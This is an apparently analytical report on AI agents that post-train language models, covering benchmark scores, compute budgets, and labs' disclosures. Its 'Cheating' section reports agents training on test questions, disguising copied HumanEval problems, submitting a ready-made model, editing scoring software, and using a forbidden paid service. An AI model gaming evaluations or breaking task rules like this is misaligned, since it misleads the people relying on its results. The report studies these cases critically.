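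The models are so small because GPU memory is limited. Updating every weight of a four-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80. LoRA would let one GPU train much larger models, but Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) went from one GPU to eight when they moved from Qwen3-4B-Base to a 35-billion-parameter model in *RSI-Master*.

Ten hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation is enough to train a four-billion-parameter model on about 600 million tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so the agent adds only about 1/60,000 of the compute used to pretrain the model. It often adds less, because many agents stop early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stop within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried giving agents 20 hours, but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

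### What the scores measure

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven benchmarks, after averaging each one over the four models. A benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (score of the makers' models − score of the base models)

so benchmarks on which ordinary post-training helps little count for more. Competition mathematics and graduate science have 45% of the weight between them, while function calling has 7%.

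| Agent or reference point | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in the first paper | 23.2 |
| Best agent in the ICML version | 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| Makers' own post-trained models | 51.1 |

Rank and colleagues published the first paper in March and later an updated version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The last four agents' scores are official results reprinted for comparison in *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a rival system.

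Much of the early improvement came from getting base models to answer in the right form. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the base models scored 8.5%, while guessing would get 25%. Opus 4.6 raised them to 25.5%, roughly the level of guessing, and this accounted for about a quarter of its overall gain. Its average on function calling rose from 1.5% to 75.9%, which accounted for more than a third of the gain. Rank and colleagues expected the climb to around 30% to be relatively easy, since an agent can get there by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its output. Qwen3-4B-Base reaches 31.7% without training if the prompt includes a few worked examples.

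GPT-5.6 Sol has moved beyond those easy gains. The models it trains score 64.0% on HumanEval, not far below the 71.5% scored by the makers' own versions. Almost 60% of the remaining gap comes from competition mathematics, where its models average 7.5% against 29.2%, and creative writing, where they average 26.4% against 70.2%. Rank and colleagues thought that matching the makers' versions would probably require reinforcement learning, training on the output of stronger models, or some new method. In their first paper, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models also used reinforcement learning.

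One benchmark aggregator lists a higher score for November, 43.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it comes from version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, which has six benchmarks instead of seven. That score can't be compared with the ones in the table, because dropping a benchmark changes the average even if every model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2% would become 44.6% without competition mathematics, or 31.5% without function calling. The makers' 51.1% would become 57.6% or 48.4%. The change of benchmarks could account for the whole difference between Opus 5.5's score and Sol's, though Opus 5.5 may well be the better agent.

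### Beating Google at function calling

Agents have trained small models to outscore the developers' own releases on some benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's release. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. Rank and colleagues count a third win on GPQA, where an agent-trained Gemma scored 33% and Google's release scored 31%, but this difference is too small to mean much because the test has only 448 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points.

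An agent with ten hours on one GPU could beat a professional team that used thousands of GPU-hours because the agent had a narrower goal. Google was making a general assistant, which has to chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and behave safely. Training that helps with one of these can hurt another, so the team had to compromise. The agent was scored only on function calling, so it could let everything else get worse. Function calling is also unusually easy to train for, because the part of BFCL used here asks for one correctly written call with exact argument values, public datasets contain many similar examples, and wrong answers are easy to spot.

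Epoch AI, which tracks the leaderboard, says the final score reflects "broad post-training competence". That fairly describes the agent, which has to handle 28 different jobs, but the models it produces are 28 specialists. The makers' 51.1% comes from four general models that each took all seven tests. The comparison would be more even if the agent had to produce one model that was tested on everything, or if Google's engineers had ten hours to work on function calling alone. The *Athanor* campaign came closer to the first setup, since its agents had to improve one model on six kinds of task at once.

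There is also reason to be careful with the 89%, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself with three of the four base models. It did so because the public copy of the dataset puts the test questions in a file labelled "train". Flagged runs are given the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the judge. This matters less given later results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's models average 94.4% on function calling across all four base models, against 85.0% for the makers' versions.

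### What better tools add

If agents know how to post-train a model but apply that knowledge badly, better procedures should help. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the way experienced people do this work into instructions and scripts for agents. The agent has to check its data against the benchmark's format, use one fixed training library, read a sample of the model's answers after each evaluation, and log every experiment before planning the next.

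With GPT-5.4 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, these tools raised the PostTrainBench score from 23.21 to 26.94. With the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash in another agent program, they raised it from 12.13 to 19.58, twice the gain. The tools seem to depend on each other. On Qwen3-4B, the full set raised GPT-5.4's score from 26.7 to 32.6, but without the training tools it scored 20.2, lower than with no tools at all. Removing only the evaluation tools, or only the logging and planning tools, also lowered the score below what it achieved with no tools. Agents without the evaluation tools failed in 22.8% of their attempts to run an evaluation, compared with 7.6% for agents with the full set.

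Yu and colleagues used an H20, a GPU that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market and that has about a seventh of an H100's peak speed for this kind of work. Their agent without tools scored 23.21, while GPT-5.4 scored 20.2 on an H100 in the first PostTrainBench paper. The two setups differ in other ways, but the slower GPU doesn't seem to have hurt the score much. For models this small, the agent's decisions appear to matter more than the speed of its GPU.

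*TrainExplorer* tries to improve those decisions. Agents tend to pick a method early and stick with it. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* that only 2.1% of consecutive training runs involved a change of strategy. TrainExplorer therefore begins by having an agent search a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that might suit the task. It then changes only one part of the data processing or training at a time to identify which change caused an improvement.

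The system scored 39.02 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as the agent. The paper compares this with 7.53 for the base models, but GLM-5.2 scored 31.70 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, so TrainExplorer itself added about 7.3 points. Both of its ideas seem to help. On Qwen3-1.7B, the score fell from 37.77 to 32.51 without the library and to 34.22 without the rule about changing one part at a time.

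TrainExplorer also gains more from a long run. In one comparison on competition mathematics, its best score rose from 13.3% (4 of 30 correct) at five hours to 33.3% (10 of 30) at ten, while Claude Code made no further progress. This run was unusually good, since TrainExplorer averaged only 11.4% on the same benchmark across all four base models.

*TREX*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a more formal way to choose the next experiment. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, arrange past experiments in a tree, where each new experiment branches off an earlier one. One agent plans the work, and another writes the code and runs it on a GPU cluster, typically with three to five variants in parallel. The next experiment branches off the node v with the highest value of

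Q_v / N_v + c √(ln N_parent / N_v)

where N_v is the number of visits to the node, Q_v is the total reward from them, and c sets how much the system favours neglected branches. Suppose c is 1 and the parent node has five visits. A branch with four visits and an average reward of 0.6 gets 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23. A branch with one visit and a reward of 0.5 gets 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77, so the system goes back to the second branch, even though it has done worse so far.

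TREX improved on human experts' recipes in several of its ten fine-tuning tasks, which range from tool use to generating molecules. Although it had a cluster, it trained only Qwen3-1.7B. Ma and colleagues chose a small model to save time and compute, leaving room for more rounds of experiments.

Another approach is to train the agent itself. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 practice tasks and recorded frontier models doing them. They kept 324 sessions after discarding those with bad habits, cheating or no improvement in the trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on those 324. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above the 27.80 that GPT-5.5 got in the same setup.

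On PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version that OpenAI introduced, the same model went from 5.80 to 53.29. These scores are higher partly because Lite uses a different scale, on which 0 means matching the base model and 100 means matching the makers' version. Lite also uses 12 pairings and five-hour runs. Human researchers ran this training, and what the model learned came from stronger models, so the agent did not improve itself. The result suggests that a few hundred good examples can give a fairly small open-weight model much of the post-training skill that frontier agents had in early 2026.

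### Cheating

The first PostTrainBench paper found a lot of cheating. In one group of runs, the judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 put HumanEval problems in its training data and labelled them synthetic. After failing to get a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to produce anything but garbage, Kimi K2.5 also submitted Alibaba's finished chat model and admitted this in the script.

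Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. In one case it copied test problems and added "_custom" to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules.

Other violations look more like forgetting. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. About seven hours in, after several attempts had failed, it used the service to generate training data. The rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

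If the judge catches an agent cheating, that run gets the base score. For an agent at Opus 4.6's level, being caught on one of the four function-calling runs would lower the overall score by about 1.4 points in a single pass through the 28 runs. If the agent instead got all four models to memorise the 30 questions in AIME 2025 without being caught, its overall score would rise by about 21.5 points, from 23.2% to 44.7%. Being caught on AIME would lower the score very little, because honest attempts averaged 5.0% and the base score is 1.7%.

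Rank and colleagues added the judge after early agents edited the scoring software and submitted ready-made models. The judge is an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex, and it is instructed to treat unclear overlap between training and test data as a violation. Gemini 3 Pro once relabelled a SmolLM3 model as a Qwen model so that the scoring script would format its prompts differently, and mentioned the trick in its final message. In March, Rank and colleagues also had to redo the affected runs of five agents that had changed the prompt format. The problem persists with better models. Lim and colleagues chose the older Opus 4.6 for their experiments partly because newer Claude models either varied widely between runs or trained on test data.

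Even honest agents get some help from the test, because they can run the scoring script as often as they like on the same questions that decide their final score, then keep the checkpoint that does best. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer per model adds 0.75 points to the overall score. TrainExplorer scores its chosen model three times and reports the mean, which reduces the effect of luck but still uses the same questions.

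Better tools can make this worse. After each evaluation, AutoTrainess has the agent look at 15 test questions and their correct answers, then write training data aimed at the model's mistakes. The PostTrainBench judge flagged Opus 4.6 for something similar, writing training examples to fix specific function-calling failures. AutoTrainess does have the agent filter its data for leaked questions, and learning from a type of mistake is different from copying the answer. But it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to new questions.

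### Hiding half the test

The obvious solution is to hide some questions from the agent, as *AutoEmbed* (El Assadi, Chung and Shah, 2026) does for embedding models. These models turn text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and search systems use them to find relevant documents. AutoEmbed splits every evaluation task in half, lets the agent develop its model on one half, and scores the result on the other. Four agents made 58 runs, each with ten hours on one H100. Their models therefore had to fit within the same memory limit as PostTrainBench's.

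An audit found no run that had trained on a hidden query together with its relevant document, but six submissions exploited the format by using prompts that depended on the names of the evaluation tasks. In one of them, the submitted encoder, the network that turns text into numbers, was byte-for-byte identical to the base model, and the prompts accounted for two-thirds of the improvement. A hidden half can't prevent this, because both halves use the same task names. El Assadi and colleagues leave open whether it counts as cheating. Choosing a good prompt for each task is a sensible way to use an embedding model, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can train one.

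The agents' results depended more on how much room for improvement the starting model had than on which agent did the work. They did well with a raw encoder that had not yet been trained to produce embeddings. All four raised its score from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8, and the best came within 1.5 points of a published embedding model of the same size, though it was 14 points behind on retrieval, the task of finding the right document. When adapting a model to legal, financial, medical or code search, they gained between 0.2 and 8.5 points. Runs that updated every weight gained 8.9 points on average, compared with 2.2 for LoRA, but the agents chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect which models they were working on. None of the four meaningfully improved an embedding model that was already strong.

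## What are the largest models that agents have post-trained?

The largest model of known size that agents have post-trained in a published experiment has 550 billion parameters. Amazon ran that experiment but has not published a score for the resulting model. There is evidence that agents can post-train models well only for models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's agents post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that could be larger than 550 billion parameters, but Anthropic doesn't disclose the sizes of its models.

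Agents with limited GPUs can run many experiments on a small model or a few on a large one. The *Athanor* campaign ran 500 jobs on a model with four billion parameters, while Amazon's agents ran a few experiments on a large model.

### One model for six kinds of task

PostTrainBench lets an agent build a separate specialized model for each test, but in the *Athanor* campaign, four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with eight GPUs each, had to raise one model's average score across six tests. Zhou and colleagues then scored the finished model on six more tests that the agents didn't know about. Each hidden test covered the same skill as one of the visible tests but used different questions, such as programming problems from 2025 instead of 2024. A scan of all the text that entered the agents' sessions found none of the hidden questions.

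| Model | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, the starting point | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, a hybrid that reasons first | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model performs about as well as Alibaba's instruct release, since its two small leads are well within the margin of error. It performs far worse than the Thinking release, which is arguably the fairer comparison. The agents trained their model on long reasoning traces, so it writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the instruct release has no separate thinking phase.

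The tie also depends on one task, ALFWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household chores step by step. The agents trained their model on recordings of successful games, and it scored 95.6, against 81.8 for the instruct release. Without that task, the agents' model would trail by 1.8 points on the visible tests and 1.2 on the hidden ones. It is weakest on logic puzzles, where it scored 63.0 and the instruct release scored 79.5.

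Even so, this target was much harder than the single benchmarks on which earlier agents had beaten Google, and the gains carried over to questions the agents had never seen. The work used public data and cost about $11,800.

### The recipe

The agents used four standard methods in turn. The table gives the best score at each stage among the models that went into the final one. These scores come from the agents' own test runs, which had shorter limits on answer length and where the final model scored 66.1 instead of 67.3.

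| Stage | Best score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.7 | 185 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 306 |
| Merging and extrapolation | 65.5 | 0 |
| Self-distillation and more merging | 66.1 | 149 |

Within an hour, each agent had assembled roughly 300,000 to 600,000 worked examples covering all six skills. It then trained the base model once on all of them. The best model at this stage scored 49.7, while the starter code scored 36.4 when Zhou and colleagues ran it unchanged.

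For reinforcement learning, the agents used 20,000 to 27,000 problems per round, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. During this stage, one agent stopped its model from repeating itself.

Then they began to combine models. Three agents had reinforcement-learning models that scored 59.6, 59.6 and 61.7. A weighted average of the three sets of weights, with half the weight on the best one, scored 63.3, higher than any of them alone. The agents then went beyond the average:

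new weights = base + f × (merged − base)

With f = 1, this gives back the merged model. With f = 1.2, every weight moves 20% further from the base than training had moved it, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.62. This raised the score to 64.0. Another agent used f = 1.3 on a different mixture and reached 65.5. Larger values of f generally improved logic but lost some knowledge. Merging needs almost no computation, so the agents could try many combinations, and most of the computation went into testing them.

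In the last stage, self-distillation, the model produced four answers to each training problem, and the agents trained it on the shortest correct one. They wanted shorter answers because many hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. However, the share of logic answers that were cut off did not fall. It was 17.4% before the first round and between 17.5% and 18.9% in the four final models.

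The method can't teach a model to solve problems that it almost never gets right. Most of the cut-off answers were for large puzzles, which the model solved so rarely that there was little to train on. One agent had also limited its reinforcement learning to puzzles with at most 16 cells. When Zhou and colleagues later doubled the length limit, the logic score didn't rise.

### Where the GPU time went

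The campaign had 3,315 GPU-hours available, and jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of them.

| Use | Share of available hours | Approximate GPU-hours | Cost at $3.49 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 40% | 1,330 | $4,600 |
| Other training | 14% | 460 | $1,600 |
| Generating answers, mostly for self-distillation | 17% | 560 | $2,000 |
| Evaluation | 22% | 730 | $2,500 |

The steps that led to the final model took about 640 GPU-hours, a fifth of the total, and someone who already had the recipe could repeat them for roughly $2,200. The agents spent most of the budget finding the recipe, including on tests and models that they abandoned.

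Each point also became much more expensive as the campaign went on. The best score passed 60 after about $2,400, or about $55 a point, while the last six points cost around $8,000, or about $1,300 a point. The operator had extended the campaign to 144 hours but ended it at 104 because the best score had risen by less than a point in the previous day.

Progress slowed partly because the agents all relied on one collection of reasoning traces, which supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first training set. None of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. At hour 36, one agent noticed this and trained a new model on different data. The new model scored about 55, while the team's best was near 62, so the agent dropped it. In the last two days, the agents added no new data to the models that led to the final one.

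The agents were good at spotting problems with the form of their data, such as examples that were too long or that the scoring program couldn't grade. They rarely checked whether the answers were right. One agent noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter for them, but never ran it. Four different models might have tried a wider range of approaches than four copies of one model. Zhou and colleagues ran only this campaign, so nobody knows how much the result would vary with another team.

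### Amazon's 30-billion-parameter model

Shi and colleagues had their agents post-train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses roughly 3 billion of them for each token, so it needs far more memory than Qwen3-4B but slightly less arithmetic per token. The agents also used LoRA, and changing the capacity of the added matrices was among the changes that helped in the first round.

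They were competing in the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, a public contest in which entrants train the same model to solve puzzles with hidden rules, such as ones about manipulating bits or equations. As of June 1, 2026, Amazon's entry ranked 8th of about 4,000. It scored 0.86, and the top human entry scored 0.87.

The human-written recipe the agents started from already scored 0.80, so less of the final score is due to the agents than in the *Athanor* campaign, where the starter code got a little over halfway to the final score. But the last few points in a contest with thousands of entrants are probably hard to gain, and the agents gained six of the seven points between the starting recipe and the leader.

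It is difficult to tell how much computing this took. Shi and colleagues describe each trial as a multi-week job on H200 GPUs, without giving the number of GPUs. Taken literally, that would be a huge amount of training for a set of puzzles. LoRA needs about 4ND FLOP, so one server with eight H200s, running for two weeks at 40% utilisation, could process

(8 × 336 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸) / (4 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹¹ tokens,

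or about 320 billion. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers say that feedback on a trial arrives after hours or days, which is easier to square with four rounds in "multiple weeks". The individual jobs were probably much shorter than the campaign.

### When the internal score stopped working

The Amazon system measured progress by an internal development score, which the agents could calculate themselves, and by the contest's public leaderboard.

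| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Internal and leaderboard scores rose together in the first two rounds, so it made sense to train more on the weakest category, equation puzzles, where the model had been stuck at about 0.65. In the third round, agents used synthetic examples to raise that score to as much as 0.82, and the overall internal score rose to 0.93, but the leaderboard score barely improved.

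The agents also tried the opposite, giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score didn't get worse. Together, these experiments suggested that equation puzzles weren't what was holding the model back in the contest, despite its poor internal scores on them.

After each round, one agent collected the results and the current leaderboard in a report, and a second agent used the report to rewrite the instructions for the next round. This time, the second agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score but should raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the categories and choosing checkpoints by a reweighted score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached its highest value.

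A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the Amazon group's own page about the project, describes another counterintuitive decision by the agents. They doubled the number of examples from one category, which raised its share of the training data from 5.9% to 11.1%. The researchers usually assumed that this would hurt the other categories, but performance outside that category improved.

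Shi and colleagues are generous in calling the change of policy a discovery on the grounds that the system changed what it counted as evidence. People had written rules that the agents couldn't edit, and those rules already gave the leaderboard priority over the internal score. They also told the system to watch the gap between the two scores and to try other kinds of change if the leaderboard stopped improving. Within those rules, the agents designed useful experiments and drew a sensible conclusion from them.

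The 0.86 is less independent than Shi and colleagues suggest by calling it a held-out score, because the system checked the leaderboard after every round and used it to guide the search. The hidden tests in the *Athanor* campaign protect better against fitting to the test. A rise from 0.85 to 0.86 in a single campaign is also weak evidence that the new policy caused the improvement. A-EVO Lab partly acknowledges this by calling the finding "un-replicated".

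### Should agents build on each other's models?

The two projects reached nearly opposite conclusions about how agents should work together. In the *Athanor* campaign, agents fetched checkpoints from one another 57 times, and the final model combined training by all four. The best model trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and merging models from different agents raised the score to 65.5.

Shi and colleagues at Amazon first built a system organized more like a human research team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation that passed unfinished work to each other. They say it failed because random differences between runs accumulated along with the intended changes, until they couldn't tell which changes had helped. They replaced it with identical agents that started afresh each round, using written lessons from earlier rounds but not the models trained in them.

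Shi and colleagues recommend their design to anyone building such a system, but their evidence doesn't support advice that broad. In the failed version, unlike the successful one, agents had specialised roles and also passed on intermediate work. The *Athanor* agents passed on their work too, and this went well, but they all did the same job. The specialised roles may therefore have caused more of Amazon's trouble than the sharing did.

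How long it takes to check a model probably matters too. A full evaluation of the four-billion-parameter model took 26 minutes, and the agents requested 255 of them. An agent could therefore find out within half an hour whether a teammate's checkpoint was bad. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which sharing helped when agents had a reliable way to tell whose results to build on. Amazon's agents had fewer chances to check, and their quick internal score became misleading.

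Sharing checkpoints helped the *Athanor* agents improve quickly, but by the fourth day they were all refining versions of one model. Amazon assigned each worker a different kind of change, which forces some variety, but it retrained from the start every round and couldn't accumulate gains through merging. Neither group tested both designs under the same conditions. An obvious next experiment would be to give agents different starting datasets and let them share checkpoints.

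The agents had also changed between June and October. Zhou and colleagues had required a set form for each recipe and approval for each experiment in earlier versions of their system, but found that these restrictions held back stronger agents. A newer model might not need the rules that Amazon needed in the spring.

### Thirty billion parameters, judged by people

A third project, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested agents more broadly at the 30-billion scale. Ten frontier models competed to turn the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, into a useful assistant. Nemotron has about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs, and $300 for its own model calls. The agents were told that people and hidden tests would judge the results, but their instructions didn't mention safety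 or name a benchmark.

All ten produced working assistants, which was not trivial, because the base model had never learned to end its answers. Huang and colleagues measured each model's progress from the base towards Nvidia's own instruct version:

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base) / (Nvidia's instruct − base)

The best model, trained by GPT-6 Astra, made a median of 76% progress across 12 benchmarks. Its gap with Nvidia's model was smaller in blind comparisons by human voters, which gave Nvidia's model a rating of 1,182 and Astra's 1,161. That difference implies that Nvidia's model would win about 53% of the time. After adjusting for the length and formatting of answers, the two models were level.

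That adjustment matters because the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. In a second stage, the agents received the votes on their own models and had three more days to improve those models. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind Nvidia's model to 35 behind on the adjusted rating. Its median answer also grew from 61 tokens to 508. Without the adjustment, Nvidia's model was still clearly ahead at the end. It won 39 of its 65 direct contests with Astra's model and lost 18.

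The 76% is lower than the agents' result in the *Athanor* campaign, but the larger model is only one possible reason. Huang and colleagues also gave each agent about a third as many GPU-hours and no teammates. Their agents had to guess what the tests would cover, whereas the *Athanor* agents could practise on visible tests of the same six skills.

More compute didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, and people still preferred the model it trained to two others whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. The ten agents used 6,905 of their 10,000 GPU-hours on 5,391 jobs, or about 1.3 GPU-hours per job. Memory errors, storage limits and queues took up much of the agents' time.

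Memory probably also influenced the agents' methods. Six of the ten used LoRA, and the other four updated every weight. Updating all 30 billion weights takes 480 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and each agent could count on only eight GPUs. It could use up to eight more, but the scheduler might take those back at any time.

Agents have post-trained models of this size with much less compute. In *RSI-Master*, they had eight H20s for 12 hours to post-train a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. That is 96 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 14 hours on one H100 because H20s are slower. The *Athanor* campaign used more than 200 times as much compute on a model about a ninth of the size.

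### What happened at 550 billion parameters

Amazon has used the same system to post-train Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use roughly a tenth of their parameters for each token. Shi and colleagues claim only that "the autonomous loop closes" at these sizes, meaning agents could get from a proposed change to a trained and evaluated model without a person running the steps.

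Model size still matters because a model too large for one server needs software to split it across many GPUs. That software can fail in ways that never come up with a four-billion-parameter model. Agents that can't handle those failures couldn't train a leading model, however good their ideas were.

But the claim would be true even if the trained models were no better than the ones the agents started with. Amazon gives no scores for them, and A-EVO Lab says the runs don't show that the results are competitive, because nobody has published a human result on the same contest with models of these sizes. Comparing the trained models with the untrained ones wouldn't have required a human result, and would at least have shown whether the training helped.

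The number of GPUs is also missing, and the number needed depends heavily on the training method. Updating every weight of the 550-billion-parameter model would take about 8.8 terabytes of memory, or at least 63 H200s. With LoRA, the frozen weights take about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each, so two servers with eight H200s each could be enough.

The training could also have taken little compute. If agents used LoRA to train the model on 100 million tokens, with 50 billion active parameters, the 4ND rule gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 14 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. That is not much more than the ten hours on a single GPU that PostTrainBench allows, though real jobs on a model this large would be less efficient.

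No public run with a stated model size above 550 billion parameters seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The run at that size demonstrated that the training setup works, but the largest model with a measured result has 30 billion parameters.

### Budgets of 20,000 GPU-hours

The next step up in compute is still mostly planned. OpenRSI, a research group, is preparing a benchmark called the OpenRSI Index. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the Amazon lab behind A-Evolve-Training jointly lead the benchmark. Agents would start from a recipe that people used in a real project and try to improve it.

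One sample task, Qwen-122B-RL-Merge, allows 20,864 H100-hours per run for reinforcement learning in five domains on a 122-billion-parameter model. That is almost seven times the GPU time of the whole *Athanor* campaign and would cost about $73,000 at the October rental price. A good result on this task would fill much of the gap between the measured work at 30 billion parameters and Amazon's unscored runs.

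Another task, Marin-Scaling-Ladder, has the agent design an optimiser for pretraining and test it on six models, from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. It allows 18,432 H100-hours, equal to 128 GPUs for six days. The budget is much larger than PreTrainBench's, but it wouldn't produce a much larger model. Training all six models takes about 3,600 GPU-hours by OpenRSI's figures, so the budget would cover them about five times.

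By the 6ND rule, training the biggest of the six, with 2.545 billion parameters, on 18.6 billion tokens should take around 200 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, but OpenRSI lists 2,932. Either the training is very inefficient or the figure includes other work, so the GPU-hours would overstate the size of the job.

OpenRSI describes these tasks as samples for a preview that "may be further adjusted". It lists the resources a run would need, but this doesn't show that an agent has completed one, so neither task should be counted as completed. The tasks do show what researchers now think is reasonable to ask of an agent. Six days on 128 GPUs is a substantial experiment even for a well-funded university group.

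### Agents that change the network itself

In all these projects, agents started a training job, waited for it to finish, and looked at the result. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a report from an AI company, describes an agent that reads the network's internal activity during training and can change the data, the objective, the rule for updating weights or the architecture as the run continues.

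Its most unusual changes are what the company calls code layers, small programs that the agent writes and adds to the network to process its internal signals alongside the ordinary layers. The idea is that a program can apply an exact rule to every input, even inputs unlike the training data, while ordinary training often produces a shortcut that works only on familiar examples. Training still adjusts the other weights and how much the network relies on each code layer.

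In one experiment, doubleAI trained a network to carry out classical algorithms. It did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers during training raised its accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. The task seems especially well suited to this method, though, because an exact program can compute the right answer.

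Another experiment used nanochat, the small open-source model behind autoresearch. The agent invented a measure called the phantom gradient to find where the network lacked something that its existing layers couldn't provide, then used it to decide which code layer to add. doubleAI also found that adding layers partway through training gave different results from including the same layers from the start.

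doubleAI ran the experiment closest to the worry about AI systems improving themselves, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as both the agent and the model it was trying to improve. With a code layer that read its own internal activity, the model raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, from 64% to 71%. If doubleAI used the same editions as Huang and colleagues, the contests had only 63 problems in total, so the gain was about four or five problems.

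An improvement from an added program is also weak evidence of how much training a model can manage for itself. *RSIGym* (2026) has a similar problem because it lets agents both fine-tune a model and rewrite the software that runs it, so a better score can come from either. In one run on software tasks, a DeepSeek agent kept the surrounding software fixed, and training alone raised the development score from 0.344 to 0.600. Comparisons like this are needed to attribute a gain to better training.

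*RSI-Env* (2026) sets up self-training more directly. In one arrangement, a model trains its own successor, which becomes the agent for the next round if it is accepted. In the other, a fixed, stronger agent such as GPT-6 Astra does all the training. Each run can last up to 30 hours on 64 A800 GPUs, with half used for training and half for running models. The maximum of 1,920 GPU-hours is less than two-thirds of the GPU time in the *Athanor* campaign, and the A800 is an older and slower chip.

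## What do AI companies let their own agents train?

In the published experiments with stated budgets, agents had at most a few thousand GPU-hours. The companies that make the strongest agents have far more computing power, so agents may already train larger models than those experiments show. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use agents in their research, and Google DeepMind says agents control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. But the companies have published very little about how many chips their agents use, how large the agents' models are, or who approves the jobs. A non-exhaustive search on December 6, 2026, found no company report that an agent had directed, without human approval, a training run as large as those for the company's best models.

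### Writing the code

The companies publish the most about how much of their code AI writes. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, and engineers' output per quarter had risen eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's code in 2024. It also cites internal documents from Meta, which in late 2025 wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. That target was for writing code and doesn't show whether Meta's agents launch training jobs.

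These percentages are a poor guide to what agents can train. Training code is only part of a company's production code. Even when agents write nearly all the training code, people may make the important decisions, as they do at Mirendil.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more useful because it also covers how much people still do. According to the report, AI has automated some components of AI research, but humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Agents therefore handled roughly one change in eight without that help. A person may still have reviewed those changes before they were merged, and the figure doesn't show how many of them affected training.

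### Running experiments

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, said on the lab's podcast on November 19 that agents already control part of the computing for the next generations of Gemini and use it to run experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* points out that Google hasn't disclosed how large that part is.

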